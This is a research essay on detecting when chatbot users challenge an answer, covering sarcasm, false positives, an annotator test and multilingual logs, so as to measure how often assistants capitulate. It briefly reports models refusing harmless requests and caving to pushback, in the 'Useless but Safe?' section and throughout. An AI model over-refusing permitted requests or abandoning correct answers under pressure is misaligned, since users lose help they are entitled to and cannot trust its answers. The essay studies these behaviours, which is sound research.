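Some labelling schemes try to separate questions that challenge from questions that only ask. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal system of debate that Henry Prakken published in 2006. Its six moves are claim, why, concede, retract, since (giving reasons for a claim) and question. A "why" challenges a statement by asking for its justification, and the other side can respond by giving reasons, making a supporting claim or retracting the statement. A "question" asks for information or the other side's opinion, without implying that anything needs defending. For example, "What makes you say Canberra?" could be a "why", while "What do you think of Canberra?" is a "question".

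Robinson and colleagues tested whether three language models could assign the six moves to 60 hand-labelled utterances, about ten for each move. They gave the models the two turns before each utterance. Macro F1 over the six labels was only 0.60 to 0.62. They then repeated the scoring for GPT-4o, the best of the three, with some labels left out.

| Labels in the test | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|
| All six | about 0.62 |
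| Without "why" | 0.76–0.78 |
| Without "question" | 0.72–0.76 |
| Without either | 0.74–0.76 |

Some increase is expected when a model has fewer labels to choose from. But leaving out both labels helped no more than leaving out one, so the model's main difficulty was telling "why" and "question" apart. If the other four labels also averaged 0.75 in the full test, "why" and "question" must have averaged about 0.36 to bring the overall figure down to 0.62.

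The instructions may have caused part of the confusion. One rule assigns every challenge that seeks a justification to "why". Another assigns any sentence containing the word "why" to that label and all other questions to "question". The rules conflict on "How do you know that?", which seeks a justification without using the word. The second rule also relies on wording, although the scheme distinguishes the labels by what the speaker is doing. In a chatbot log, it would classify "Why is the sky blue?" as a challenge and "Are you sure?" as a neutral question.

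Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, similarly distinguish "question", used for expressing doubt about whether something is true or worthwhile, from "inquire", used for requesting information. To predict when online discussions would turn hostile, they had the open model gpt-oss-120b label each sentence with one or more of 50 acts or "other". The labels also include "disagree", "refute" and "deny". The "challenge" label means daring someone to do something, so it doesn't correspond to a challenge turn.

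Their instructions ask the model to consider why a sentence might not mean what it literally says, including figurative language, indirectness and covert aggression. In one of their examples, someone in a dispute writes "Yeah, you're right" and then appears to let the other person redefine terms at will. The sentence literally expresses agreement, but the model labels it as disagreeing and criticising.

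To check the model's labels, one of the researchers labelled 85 sentences from 30 replies. Kappa between the researcher and the model was 0.53 over all 51 labels, and 0.88 when Yuan and colleagues merged the labels into five broad classes. The higher figure doesn't measure how well the model finds challenges, because the merger puts "agree" and "disagree" in one class and "question" and "inquire" in another, so a model could confuse the labels in each pair and still score perfectly. The researcher also used the model's instructions as a labelling guide, which probably raised agreement.

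Biswas and Lin's "checking" label doesn't require this difficult distinction, so their reviewer's high agreement with the label doesn't show that a model can pick out the doubts.

### What makes a turn sarcastic

*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) describes sarcasm as a gap between what someone literally says and what they mean, which the speaker uses to distance themselves from an earlier statement, often with contempt. If the earlier statement is the assistant's answer, a sarcastic reply is normally a challenge. But users can be sarcastic about other things. If a chatbot tells a user that their tax return is due on Monday and they reply "Wonderful, my favourite hobby", they are complaining about taxes and accept the date. To detect sarcastic challenges, a program therefore has to identify the target of the sarcasm as well as the sarcasm itself.

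Oprea and Magdy had a linguist sort 777 sarcastic tweets into six categories. The chatbot versions below are invented.

| Category | Tweets | A chatbot version |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm: says the opposite of the truth and criticises the addressee | 324 | "You're a real geography expert" |
| Irony: says the opposite of the truth without obvious criticism of the addressee | 245 | "I love doing my homework twice" |
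| Satire: seems to support the addressee but mocks them | 82 | "Of course, and Paris is the capital of Italy" |
| Overstatement: exaggerates | 64 | "That's the worst answer in human history" |
| Rhetorical question: implies an answer at odds with the facts | 50 | "Did you learn that at geography school?" |
| Understatement: plays something down | 12 | "That's very slightly off" |

A detector can correctly label the overstatement and the understatement even if it takes them literally, because both say that the answer is bad. The other two are harder to detect as challenges. The first example is praise if taken literally. The satirical one opens with agreement and then makes an absurd statement about a different country, so a detector could mistake it for a change of subject.

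Early programs looked for sarcasm in mismatches within a sentence, such as a positive verb with an unpleasant situation. "Great, another invented fact" has a similar mismatch between "great" and "invented". Exaggeration, exclamation marks and emoji are also cues, though people use all of these sincerely too. Sarcasm doesn't require any of these cues. One tweet in the collection thanks a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing. The tweeter explained that the writer had berated them in front of the audience, which readers couldn't have known from the tweet.

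In a log, the assistant's last reply can help show whether a remark is sarcastic. If the assistant has just placed the capital of Australia in Austria, "You're a real geography expert" is almost certainly sarcastic. If it has correctly answered Canberra, the same words could be sincere, or they could be sarcasm from a user who wrongly believes the capital is Sydney. A detector that checks whether the reply was correct can mistake this sarcasm for praise. The user's earlier messages may help. A user who has already written "No, it's Sydney" twice is probably being sarcastic.

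Typed logs also lack the speaker's voice. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) tested models on one English and one Chinese dataset. Adding sound to text and video raised F1 from 67.4% to 74.7% on one dataset and from 64.6% to 73.3% on the other, while adding text to sound and video raised it by only 3.2 and 2.1 percentage points. The loss may be smaller in typed conversations, because users who type have to make their sarcasm clear through words and punctuation, and may do so more deliberately than speakers.

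### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Before *iSarcasm*, researchers usually collected sarcastic texts by searching for tags such as #sarcasm or by asking annotators which texts sounded sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy instead asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones that they had posted themselves. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it sincerely. A search for the usual sarcasm tags would have found none of the collected tweets.

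The researchers then showed 459 of the tweets to other people and took the majority view of three readers for each.

| | Readers say sarcastic | Readers say not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Writer did not | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm (26 of 87). Of the tweets they took for sarcasm, 45% were sincere (50 of 111). The readers also disagreed with each other, with a kappa between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair. Oprea and Magdy had tried to reduce such disagreement by recruiting readers of the same gender and country.

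Annotators can mislabel indirect or sarcastic disagreement in a gold set because they see only the log and usually can't ask the user what they meant, especially in an anonymous collection such as WildChat. Suppose annotators recognise 70% of sarcastic challenges and a detector finds 80% of those. The detector's measured recall is 80%, but its true recall would be only 56% if it found none of the challenges the annotators missed.

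Annotators of chatbot logs can see the assistant's reply, while the readers in this experiment saw only the tweet, even when it was a response to someone else. The 30% figure may therefore be too high for chatbot logs, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

Users occasionally explain what they meant. A method called reactive supervision collects texts whose writers later add something like "I was being sarcastic". A researcher could search a chatbot log for such remarks and label the user's previous message as sarcastic. But Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022) point out in *SemEval-2022 Task 6* that people write this when someone has misunderstood them, so the method probably collects unusually confusing examples. In a chatbot log, it would favour sarcasm that the assistant took literally.

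### How well programs detect sarcasm

Oprea and Magdy trained several programs that had done well on earlier datasets, including one with an F1 of 0.874 on tweets collected by hashtag. On Oprea and Magdy's dataset, the best program had an F1 of 0.364, compared with 0.616 for the human readers. It found 79% of the sarcastic tweets, but fewer than a quarter of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic. Calling every tweet sarcastic would have given an F1 of 0.32. On the earlier datasets, the programs had apparently learned to recognise a more obvious kind of sarcasm, or quirks in how researchers had collected it.

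Abu Farha and colleagues followed this up with iSarcasmEval, a competition to detect sarcasm in English and Arabic texts labelled by their own writers. The English test had 1,400 texts, 200 of them sarcastic, and 43 teams took part. A simple classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, reached an F1 of 0.348. The winning team combined three larger models, with extra training data and information about emoji and parts of speech, and reached 0.605. The next two teams reached 0.569 and 0.530. If the winning system's precision and recall were equal, it found about 121 of the 200 sarcastic texts and wrongly flagged about 79 others.

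The winner's score is close to that of the human readers in the earlier study, but the two tests aren't comparable. The earlier test used tweets that people had already posted, while the competition's test used texts written on request. People asked to be sarcastic may make their sarcasm more obvious than they normally would.

The competition took place before ChatGPT appeared, and today's models may do much better. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes large language models as the best current sarcasm detectors, though sensitive to prompt wording and weaker on cultural nuance. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) concludes that a model's size doesn't guarantee that it will understand sarcasm, especially sarcasm that depends on context or culture.

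Some recent sarcasm tests give the model no context. *Small Wins Big* (2026) tested four open models on sentences that mix Hindi and English, giving them one sentence at a time and having them answer only "Sarcastic" or "Non-Sarcastic". This is a reasonable test of whether a model can spot sarcasm in a single sentence, but a model couldn't tell whether "You're a real geography expert" was sarcastic without seeing what came before it. A model's score on such a test could understate or overstate its performance on a log, where it would have the assistant's reply to help it but would also have to decide whether the user was mocking that reply or something else.

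### How sarcasm affects the count

It is unclear how common sarcastic challenges are in chatbot logs. None of the chatbot labelling schemes compared earlier has a label for sarcasm, so the frequencies based on them can't be used to estimate this. The sarcasm datasets can't be used either. In *iSarcasm*, about one tweet in six is sarcastic, but only because the researchers asked each person for one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones, then removed unsuitable examples.

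A detector that misses sarcastic challenges undercounts challenges. If 5% of challenges are sarcastic and the detector misses them all, its recall can't exceed 95%. The measured capitulation rate could also be too high or too low, depending on whether assistants yield to sarcastic challenges less or more often than to others.

Running a separate sarcasm detector over the log to recover the missing turns could easily make the count worse. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 follow-ups are sarcastic challenges, and that the detector is as accurate as the readers in *iSarcasm*, who recognised 70% of sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagged 13% of sincere ones. It would find 70 of the 100 challenges and add about 1,300 false alarms. The real rate would probably be lower, since few people would take a follow-up like "And New Zealand?" for sarcasm, but even a rate of 1% would add 99 false alarms, more than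 the 70 challenges found. It's probably safer to use one detector that reads the assistant's answer and decides whether the user is challenging it, with a few sarcastic examples in its instructions.

Measuring how often sarcasm occurs would require a large gold set. If 1% of follow-ups were sarcastic challenges, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10, but the count could easily be 4 or 16 by chance. Annotators would need to read around 10,000 follow-ups to estimate the share to within about a fifth of its value, and their estimate would still cover only the sarcasm they recognised.

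## Which follow-up turns look like challenges but are not?

Most follow-up turns carry the conversation forward, so a detector that mistakes even a small share of them for challenges produces many false alarms. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which takes its examples from WildChat, reports that 27.07% of users' messages open a conversation, 40.40% make a new request, 26.51% are re-attempts with feedback on the earlier reply, 4.77% are re-attempts without feedback, and 1.25% are praise. Excluding opening messages, new requests make up 55% of follow-ups and re-attempts with feedback make up 36%, which is about twice the share that Biswas and Lin's model labelled as challenging or checking. Part of the gap probably comes from users who ask for something different without suggesting that the first answer was wrong.

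### Refinements and new constraints

A user who asks for a story and then types "Make it shorter" wants a different text but hasn't said the first one was bad. A detector may flag the turn because it refers to the assistant's reply and asks for a change, as many corrections do. New constraints also often contain a negation. For example, "No nuts, please" starts with the same word as the correction "No, it's Sydney".

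The request to make a pasta recipe vegan looks like a challenge but is not one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues added the filter described earlier because of such cases. Gemini-3-Flash, which did the filtering, kept only 47.9% of the extracted feedback as relevant to everyone who asks the same question. Their prompt defines relevant feedback as pointing out a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or crucial missing information. It lists "Make it shorter" and "I don't like your tone" as irrelevant, and the guidelines for the human reviewer add "Rewrite this as a poem" and "I prefer bullet points".

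The reviewer confirmed 86.1% of the sampled verdicts and rejected 7.3%. If all the rejected verdicts erred in the same direction, the true share of relevant items would be about 41% or 55%, depending on the direction. So roughly half of the extracted feedback depended on the user's taste or circumstances.

That half is not the same as the share of false alarms in a count of challenges, because the filter may discard real corrections, such as "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", and keep turns that aren't challenges. For example, if a recipe leaves out the oven temperature and the user asks for it, the filter may keep the turn because every other user would need the temperature too, but the user has only asked a question.

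Researchers who study coding agents disagree about whether refinements count as corrections. Under the instructions for the *SWE-chat* detector, a changed requirement is a correction. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) labels corrections separately from changes of direction and from clarifications or restatements, and allows a message two of these labels only when it has clearly independent parts. It also has separate fields for what the agent did wrong, such as misunderstanding the user or ignoring an instruction. These fields make false positives easier to find, because a researcher can search for messages labeled as corrections where no agent mistake was recorded.

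### Requests for more detail

Users often ask for more because a reply was short, unclear or cut off. In their study of simulated users, Liu and colleagues define a continuation request as one made when the chatbot's reply seems incomplete or interrupted, such as "keep going", "finish the list" or "more". They label "I'm confused about your last point, please re-explain" as a request for clarification. A detector may flag either kind as a challenge because the user found the reply lacking. But a user who asks for the rest of a list accepts the part they have, and a confused user hasn't understood the point well enough to reject it.

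Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Mixtral in 2024 and considered many of its 76 false alarms debatable. In one conversation, a user said they wanted to know how the assistant worked. The assistant explained that it was a language model and invited more questions, and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this as a request for clarification. The researchers regarded it as a new request but could see why someone might read it as a sign of missing information.

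The case is debatable only because their feedback category covers any request for something the reply should have contained. Under the narrower definition of a challenge turn, it is plainly a false positive, because the user doesn't question anything the assistant said. Using the narrower definition resolves some of the disagreements that the broad category creates.

Some follow-up turns are ambiguous. A user who asks "Why Canberra and not Sydney?" may be curious about the history or may suspect a mistake. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) distinguishes such turns with separate labels for users who reject a response, seek confirmation because they are unsure, or ask for more detail on something the response already covered. It also has a label for users who supply information the assistant asked for, which would cover "No, just a headache" in reply to a question about fever.

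### Requests to try again

The meaning of "try again" depends on the task. After a factual or arithmetic answer, it nearly always implies that the answer was wrong, because a second version of a correct answer would be of little use. After a poem, the user may have disliked the first one or may just want another to choose from. Liu and colleagues define a regeneration request as asking the chatbot to redo an unsatisfactory output, so an annotator has to infer whether the user was dissatisfied, often without any clue from the wording.

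A word list can't distinguish challenges from follow-ups that only look like them. *PersonaForge* (2026) searches real sessions for user corrections with a list that includes "try again", "redo" and "fix" alongside "wrong" and "mistake". "Fix the grammar in this paragraph" would match, although it is a new request. *PersonaForge* counts a session as containing a correction if any message after the first matches, so longer sessions are more likely to be counted by mistake. If each ordinary follow-up had a 5% chance of matching, a session with ten of them and no corrections would have about a 40% chance of being counted.

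Regeneration requests are common enough to inflate a count of challenges. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, re-attempts without feedback make up 6.5% of follow-ups. If another 10% of follow-ups were challenges, a detector that wrongly flagged every re-attempt but made no other errors would report a challenge rate of 16.5%.

### Changed minds and slips

A user who seems to be correcting the assistant may be correcting their own slip. For example, a user who asked for the capital of Australia but meant Austria might reply to "Canberra" with "Sorry, I meant Austria". The assistant answered the question as written, so the user is correcting only themselves. "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python" has similar wording, but it could be either kind of turn. It corrects the user's own slip if they originally asked for Python, and the assistant's interpretation if they named no language.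 A detector needs the original request to tell these cases apart.

Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, studied whether models notice when users contradict themselves. They use three labels:

- Normal dialogue means that the new message is compatible with what the user asked for earlier.
- Explicit revision means that the user openly changes, replaces or cancels an earlier requirement, for example with "change it to" or by naming an incompatible replacement.
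- Implicit conflict means that the new request clashes with an earlier one and the user doesn't acknowledge it. In their example, a user planning a quiet trip with young children asks to add a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show.

Explicit revisions and implicit conflicts are clashes between two things the user wants, so neither is a challenge to the assistant. Explicit revisions are more likely to be mistaken for challenges, because users also write "not this but that" when they correct an answer. The scheme has no label for turns like "No, it's Sydney", so it can't detect challenges. But a detector's instructions could adapt the scheme's comparison and have it check whether the new message conflicts with the assistant's answer or only with the user's own earlier request.

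Wang and colleagues built their first test set, WildChat-UC, from a sample of 4,000 WildChat conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. They narrowed these to 152 that seemed best suited to the task, on subjects such as writing, coding and planning. Two annotators labelled the last user message in each and agreed with a kappa of 0.87. Most messages were normal dialogue, a few were explicit revisions and none was a reliable implicit conflict.

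The annotators therefore wrote new user messages to follow the real conversations, and three other people checked whether each message was natural and fitted its label. The set has 60 implicit conflicts, 20 explicit revisions and 20 normal turns. It can't show how often users contradict themselves without saying so. The original 152 conversations contained no such cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% in similar conversations.

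Wang and colleagues gave 16 language models the conversations and the three definitions. The models recognised 25.0% of the implicit conflicts on average, and the best, Kimi K2.6, recognised 53.3%. They often labelled the ones they missed as normal dialogue. Their average scores imply that they classified about 83% of the normal turns and explicit revisions correctly. When the researchers let the models reply to the user, the models pointed out only 19.8% of the implicit conflicts.

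Mistaking an implicit conflict for normal dialogue has little effect on a count of challenges, because neither is a challenge. Mistaking an explicit revision for a correction of the assistant would distort the count, but this test can't measure that error because it contains no challenges.

The experiment also shows why a challenge detector needs different context from an implicit-conflict detector. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,487 artificial examples, which raised its recall for implicit conflicts from 12.6% to 84.1% across WildChat-UC and two similar sets. It did best when they kept only the beginning and end of each earlier assistant reply. Deleting all of the replies lowered its F1 by only 2.5 percentage points, because the model was comparing the user's messages with each other. A challenge detector needs the assistant's reply to recognise "No, it's Sydney"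 as a challenge.

Users also raise possible changes and then decide against them. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models handle this on 414 tasks in tool use, coding, databases and mathematics. In one example, a user calculates the price of four bags, suggests buying two, and then either drops the idea or adopts it. The right answer is $300 if they drop it and $150 if they adopt it.

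The models solved 55.4% of the tasks when the user suggested no change. Accuracy was 8.06 percentage points lower when the user suggested a change and rejected it, and 5.55 points lower when the user accepted it. Two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, so about half of the 8.06-point drop could come from the extra discussion alone. But the models also tended to act on the rejected idea. In an analysis of ten models, 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content.

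This affects how to label both the user's turn and the assistant's reply. In "No, keep it at four bags", the user turns down their own suggestion, but a word list could flag the message as a dispute. If the assistant then answers $150, it has lost track of the request, not yielded to a challenge. Had the user adopted the change, $150 would be correct and not a capitulation. The label is harder to choose when the user has asked for advice, as in some of the suggestions Chen and colleagues print, which end with a question such as "Would this be suitable?" If the assistant recommends the change and the user still says no, the user is rejecting the assistant's advice as well as their own idea. The dialogues were constructed for the experiment, so they don't show how often these cases occur in logs.

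### Complaints about a refusal

Users may object to a refusal as strongly as they would dispute a fact. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations that begin with a request that looks suspicious but has a harmless purpose. In one, the user wants to know how people imitate a celebrity on Instagram and protests, "Why won't you help me with this?" A detector is likely to flag this turn because the user clearly thinks the assistant should have behaved differently. But a refusal is a decision about what to do, so an assistant that reverses it hasn't abandoned an answer.

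Some complaints include a real dispute. The same simulated user says parody accounts aren't illegal. If the assistant had refused on the grounds that they were, the user would be contesting a factual claim as well as the refusal.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish pushback, which adds no information, from clarifications such as explaining that the question is for a marketing class. Across 14 models, the first reply contained 10.5% to 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed. By the end of the conversation, the range was 37.0% to 75.2% if the user had clarified their purpose at least once, and 15.3% to 49.6% if they had only pushed back, rephrased the request or made remarks such as "I see". The increase without clarification doesn't prove that the models gave in to pressure, because the score adds up information from all replies and so cannot fall. The increase with clarification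 includes many cases in which the model became more helpful after learning why the user wanted the information. Counting those cases as capitulations would penalise models for responding to a good reason.

### Pasted error messages

A programmer may run code and paste the error message into the chat without comment. The message often contains words such as "error", "failed" and "invalid", which a word list will match. The user's meaning depends on where the error came from. If the assistant wrote the code, the message may show that the code is faulty, or only that the user's computer lacks a required library. If the user wrote the code, they are asking for help with their own mistake.

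*PersonaForge* removes blocks of code before it searches for correction words. This excludes error messages formatted as code, but not those pasted as ordinary text. It also discards the evidence when the assistant's code did fail. *SWE-chat* uses a separate label, "failure report", for turns in which users report bugs or errors in the agent's output. This is safer because researchers can decide later whether to include these turns, although *SWE-chat* still counts them as pushback. Its instructions also tell the model to lean towards pushback when a user writes "never mind", though the user may only mean that they no longer need the answer.

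Even a genuine failure report is a poor test of capitulation, because the error message is evidence that something went wrong and gives the assistant a reason to rewrite its code.

### Role-play, test prompts and quotations

In role-play, an accusation may be part of the story. If the user has asked the assistant to play a pirate captain, "That's a lie, captain!" is addressed to the character. A detector that is given only the latest exchange can miss this, because the user may have set up the role-play many turns earlier. Users can also step out of the story to make a real correction, as in "You're supposed to be the captain, not the narrator". Role-play is about three times as common in LMSYS-Chat-1M as in WildChat, so it probably causes more false alarms there.

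A user testing the assistant may type "No, it's Sydney" without believing it. Whether this turn is a false positive depends on the purpose of the count. Including it inflates an estimate of how often people dispute answers. But a study of how often the assistant gives in can use it, because it puts the same pressure on the assistant as a sincere correction. Logs rarely show which users were testing.

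Users also give assistants text to translate, edit or discuss. A user who writes "Translate 'You're wrong, and I can prove it' into French" isn't denying anything. Users may also paste an exam question about which statement is incorrect. A detector's instructions can exclude disagreement inside text that the user wants the assistant to work on, but they shouldn't exclude every quotation, because "My teacher wrote 'wrong' next to your answer" is an indirect challenge.

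None of the detector tests described so far gives a separate false-positive rate for role-play, test prompts or quotations, so the share of false positives each one causes is unknown. Researchers could measure it by having annotators record the reason for each false positive in a gold set.

### A test for annotators

Annotators can separate most of these turns from challenges by asking three questions in order:

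1. Does the turn target something the assistant said or chose?
2. Does it imply that this was, or may have been, wrong when the assistant said or chose it?
3. Would complying mean giving up a position, in the sense of a claim or judgement that the assistant had put forward?

A turn isn't a challenge if the answer to either of the first two questions is no. The words "when the assistant said or chose it" exclude turns where users have changed their minds, because the reply suited the request at the time. The third question determines whether the turn counts toward a capitulation rate. A turn that corrects a misread or ignored request is still a correction, but it doesn't count toward the rate. A complaint about a refusal gets its own label.

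| The user's turn | What came before | 1 | 2 | 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it's Sydney" | The assistant said Canberra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correction |
| "Make it shorter" | A story, with no length requested | Yes | No | – | Refinement |
| "Make it shorter" | A 500-word story, after a request for 100 words | Yes | Yes | No | Correction, outside the rate |
| "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python" | A Python script, with no language requested | Yes | Yes | No | Correction, outside the rate |
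| "Sorry, I meant Austria" | A correct answer about Australia | No | – | – | User's own slip |
| "Why won't you help me with this?" | A refusal | Yes | Yes | No | Complaint about a refusal |
| "That's a lie, captain!" | A pirate story | No | – | – | Role-play |
| "Try again" | A poem | Yes | ? | – | Undecidable |
| An error message with no comment | Code from the assistant, which the user may have edited | ? | ? | – | Undecidable |
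| "Are you sure?" | The assistant said Canberra | Yes | ? | Yes | Undecidable; counts as doubt by convention |

The two "Make it shorter" rows have identical wording and can be told apart only by the original request. Annotators may be unable to classify the last three turns even after reading the whole conversation, because the log may not show whether the user disliked the poem, ran the assistant's code unchanged or suspected a mistake. As before, a bare "Are you sure?" can still count as a doubt in a capitulation rate.

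Annotators should mark the other undecidable turns as undecidable rather than guess. If they find 100 clear challenges and 40 undecidable turns among 1,000 follow-ups, researchers can report that between 10% and 14% are challenges. Guessing would produce a single figure in that range, and readers couldn't tell how much of it was guesswork.

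## What changes when the logs are in many languages?

Most of the accuracy figures above come from English conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded other languages from their 2024 gold set and again kept only English for their 2026 study, this time to make annotation possible. Shaikh and colleagues filtered WildChat to English. Biswas and Lin also used only English conversations, and limited those from WildChat to the United States. These choices are reasonable because researchers can't label conversations they can't read, but they leave the detectors' accuracy in other languages unknown.

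The problem arises when researchers apply such a detector to a whole log. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their 2024 detector on 334,319 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the filter they describe for that run removes short conversations but does not select by language. If those conversations had the same mix of languages as the whole corpus, about 73,500 were in languages that the hand-labelled test left out.

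### The languages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zhao and colleagues used a language-identification program on both corpora and report each language's share of turns.

| Language | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Chinese | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| Russian | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| French | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| German | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Other | 14.7% | 11.3% |

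If follow-ups have the same mix of languages as other turns, about 750,000 of WildChat's 1.6 million follow-ups are not in English. The larger WildChat-4.8M covers more than 70 languages, according to *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web. The table puts Portuguese under "other", although Zheng and colleagues found that it was the second most common language in LMSYS-Chat-1M by number of conversations.

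### How disagreement differs between languages

A word list made for English fails in other languages even after translation. The Chinese character 不 means "not", but a search for it would flag both 不对 ("not right") and 不错 ("not bad"), which is usually praise. Detectors that use the assistant's replies have the same problem. Seven of the eleven features that Biswas and Lin record in those replies depend on lists of phrases, so only the other four, such as web links, would carry over to another language unchanged.

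Similarity tests also depend on how a language forms words. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Name the capital of Australia" share 4 of 7 distinct words, a similarity of 0.57. In Russian, the same pair could be "Kakaya stolitsa Avstralii?" and "Nazovi stolitsu Avstralii". These questions share only 1 of 5 distinct words, a similarity of 0.20, because the word for "capital" changes its ending. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would treat each question as a single word and find no overlap.

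Some languages express doubt with a particle, a small word that has little meaning of its own. A Russian user who writes "Razve Kanberra stolitsa?" is asking whether Canberra is the capital, and *razve* adds that they had believed otherwise. A translator can keep the doubt by writing "Is Canberra really the capital?", but a translation that drops the particle turns the challenge into an ordinary request for information.

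Polite phrasing can also make a sentence appear to mean its opposite. "Shidonī de wa nai deshō ka" is, almost word for word, "Is it not Sydney, I wonder?", but Japanese speakers often use this form to suggest tactfully that the answer *is* Sydney. A detector that takes the negation literally would classify the turn as ruling Sydney out. Japanese and Korean verb endings also mark how polite the speaker is being. A user who switches from polite to plain endings after a wrong answer may be annoyed, and most English translations would remove that evidence.

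Short answers to negative statements are especially easy to mislabel. Suppose the assistant says that Sydney is not the capital of Australia. The table gives typical replies in four languages.

| Language | The user agrees that it isn't | The user insists that it is |
|---|---|---|
| English | "No, it isn't" | "Yes, it is" |
| German | "Nein" | "Doch" |
| French | "Non" | "Si" |
| Japanese | "Hai" (yes) | "Iie" (no) |

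When replying to a negative statement, English speakers choose "yes" or "no" to match the fact, while Japanese speakers choose based on whether they agree with the statement. If a program translates "iie" as "No", a detector that applies English usage will probably classify the reply as agreement and miss the challenge. It may also classify "hai", which signals agreement, as a challenge. German has "doch" and French has "si" for contradicting a negative statement, but English has no one-word equivalent.

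### Mixed languages and second-language users

Users also mix languages within a message. A user in India might write "Nahi yaar, capital toh Sydney hai" ("No, mate, the capital is Sydney"), with Hindi grammar, one English noun and Latin letters throughout. An English word list would not flag this, and a Hindi one would miss it too if its entries were in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Programmers sometimes paste an English error message and add one line in their own language. A program that identifies the language from the whole message will probably label the turn as English, even though the user's own words are in, say, Russian.

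Many people write to chatbots in a second language. Zhao and colleagues report that about 27% of WildChat's users have internet addresses in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, but 53% of its turns are in English. Users in other English-speaking countries explain part of this difference, and heavier use by native speakers may also contribute, but people who learned English later probably wrote a good share of the English turns.

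People writing in English as a second language may sound blunt or hesitant because of their English, not their opinion of the answer. Alnasser and colleagues treat "I don't think that's quite right" as a mild challenge and "That's completely false" as a strong one, but a learner may know only the second phrasing. A learner who writes "Maybe it is wrong?" may be quite sure the answer is wrong but unsure of the grammar. Researchers who compare how strongly people object should therefore avoid treating all English turns as one group.

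### Identifying the language of a short turn

To calculate accuracy or challenge rates by language, researchers need to know what language each turn is in. Programs identify the language by comparing a text with the letters and words typical of each language, and a short turn gives them little to compare. "No" is a rejection in English, Spanish and Italian but an informal "yeah" in Polish. "Si" contradicts a negative in French but means "yes" in Spanish when the user leaves out the accent.

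Published counts suggest that results depend heavily on the language-identification program. Zheng and colleagues found 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues list 65 for the same corpus. Zhao and colleagues used a different program and, at least for WildChat, ignored languages with 100 prompts or fewer. The cut-off may explain much of the gap, but the first program may also have misidentified the language of some short messages. Results vary even more for ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared online. Zhao and colleagues put English at 92% of its turns and Chinese at 0.2%, whereas *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) reports just over 70% of conversations in English and about 6% in Simplified Chinese. The two studies may have used different versions of the collection, which could also explain the difference.

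Small labelling errors matter most for less common languages. If a program labelled 1% of WildChat's English turns as Spanish, those turns would make up about one in six of all turns labelled Spanish. They would tend to be short turns such as "no", which could raise the apparent challenge rate among Spanish speakers. Researchers can avoid many of these errors by removing code and pasted text, identifying the language from all of a user's messages in the conversation, and then checking separately for turns where the user switched languages.

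### Translation, direct labelling or a multilingual classifier

Researchers have three main ways to run a detector on a multilingual log:

- They can translate each conversation into English and use a detector made for English.
- They can give a language model the original text and ask it for a label.
- They can train one classifier on labelled turns from several languages.

Translating the logs into one language lets the researcher use a single detector and read everything it flags. But translation lowers recall, as a filter does, because some challenges are lost before the detector runs. If 80% of challenges are still recognisable after translation and the detector finds 70% of those, overall recall is 56%. Translation also makes some corrections meaningless. A French user who wants a formal letter may write "J'ai dit « vous », pas « tu »", which becomes "I said 'you', not 'you'" in English.

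The program also has to translate the assistant's answer, because the detector needs it for comparison. User messages in WildChat average 296 tokens and replies 441, so translating one exchange for each of the 750,000 non-English follow-ups would mean writing roughly 550 million tokens. The real figure is probably lower, because opening requests tend to be longer than follow-ups. A model that labels the original text only has to read each exchange and write a short label.

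Direct labelling also keeps the particles, verb endings and puns on *vous*. But a model may handle some languages better than others, and the instructions can widen the difference. For example, a model might not extend the *SWE-chat* rule about phrases such as "I said" to their Korean equivalents, and then the rule would raise recall only in English. Examples in each of the main languages should help, but researchers would have to test this.

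A single multilingual classifier takes the least work. It can learn from English labels and apply some of that to other languages, but its scores may not mean the same thing in each. A threshold that catches 70% of English challenges might catch only 40% of Thai ones, so researchers need to set a threshold for each language using labelled turns in that language. Training a separate classifier for every language would avoid this but takes far more labelling. For example, Alloatti and colleagues used 7,585 hand-tagged messages for one Italian chatbot.

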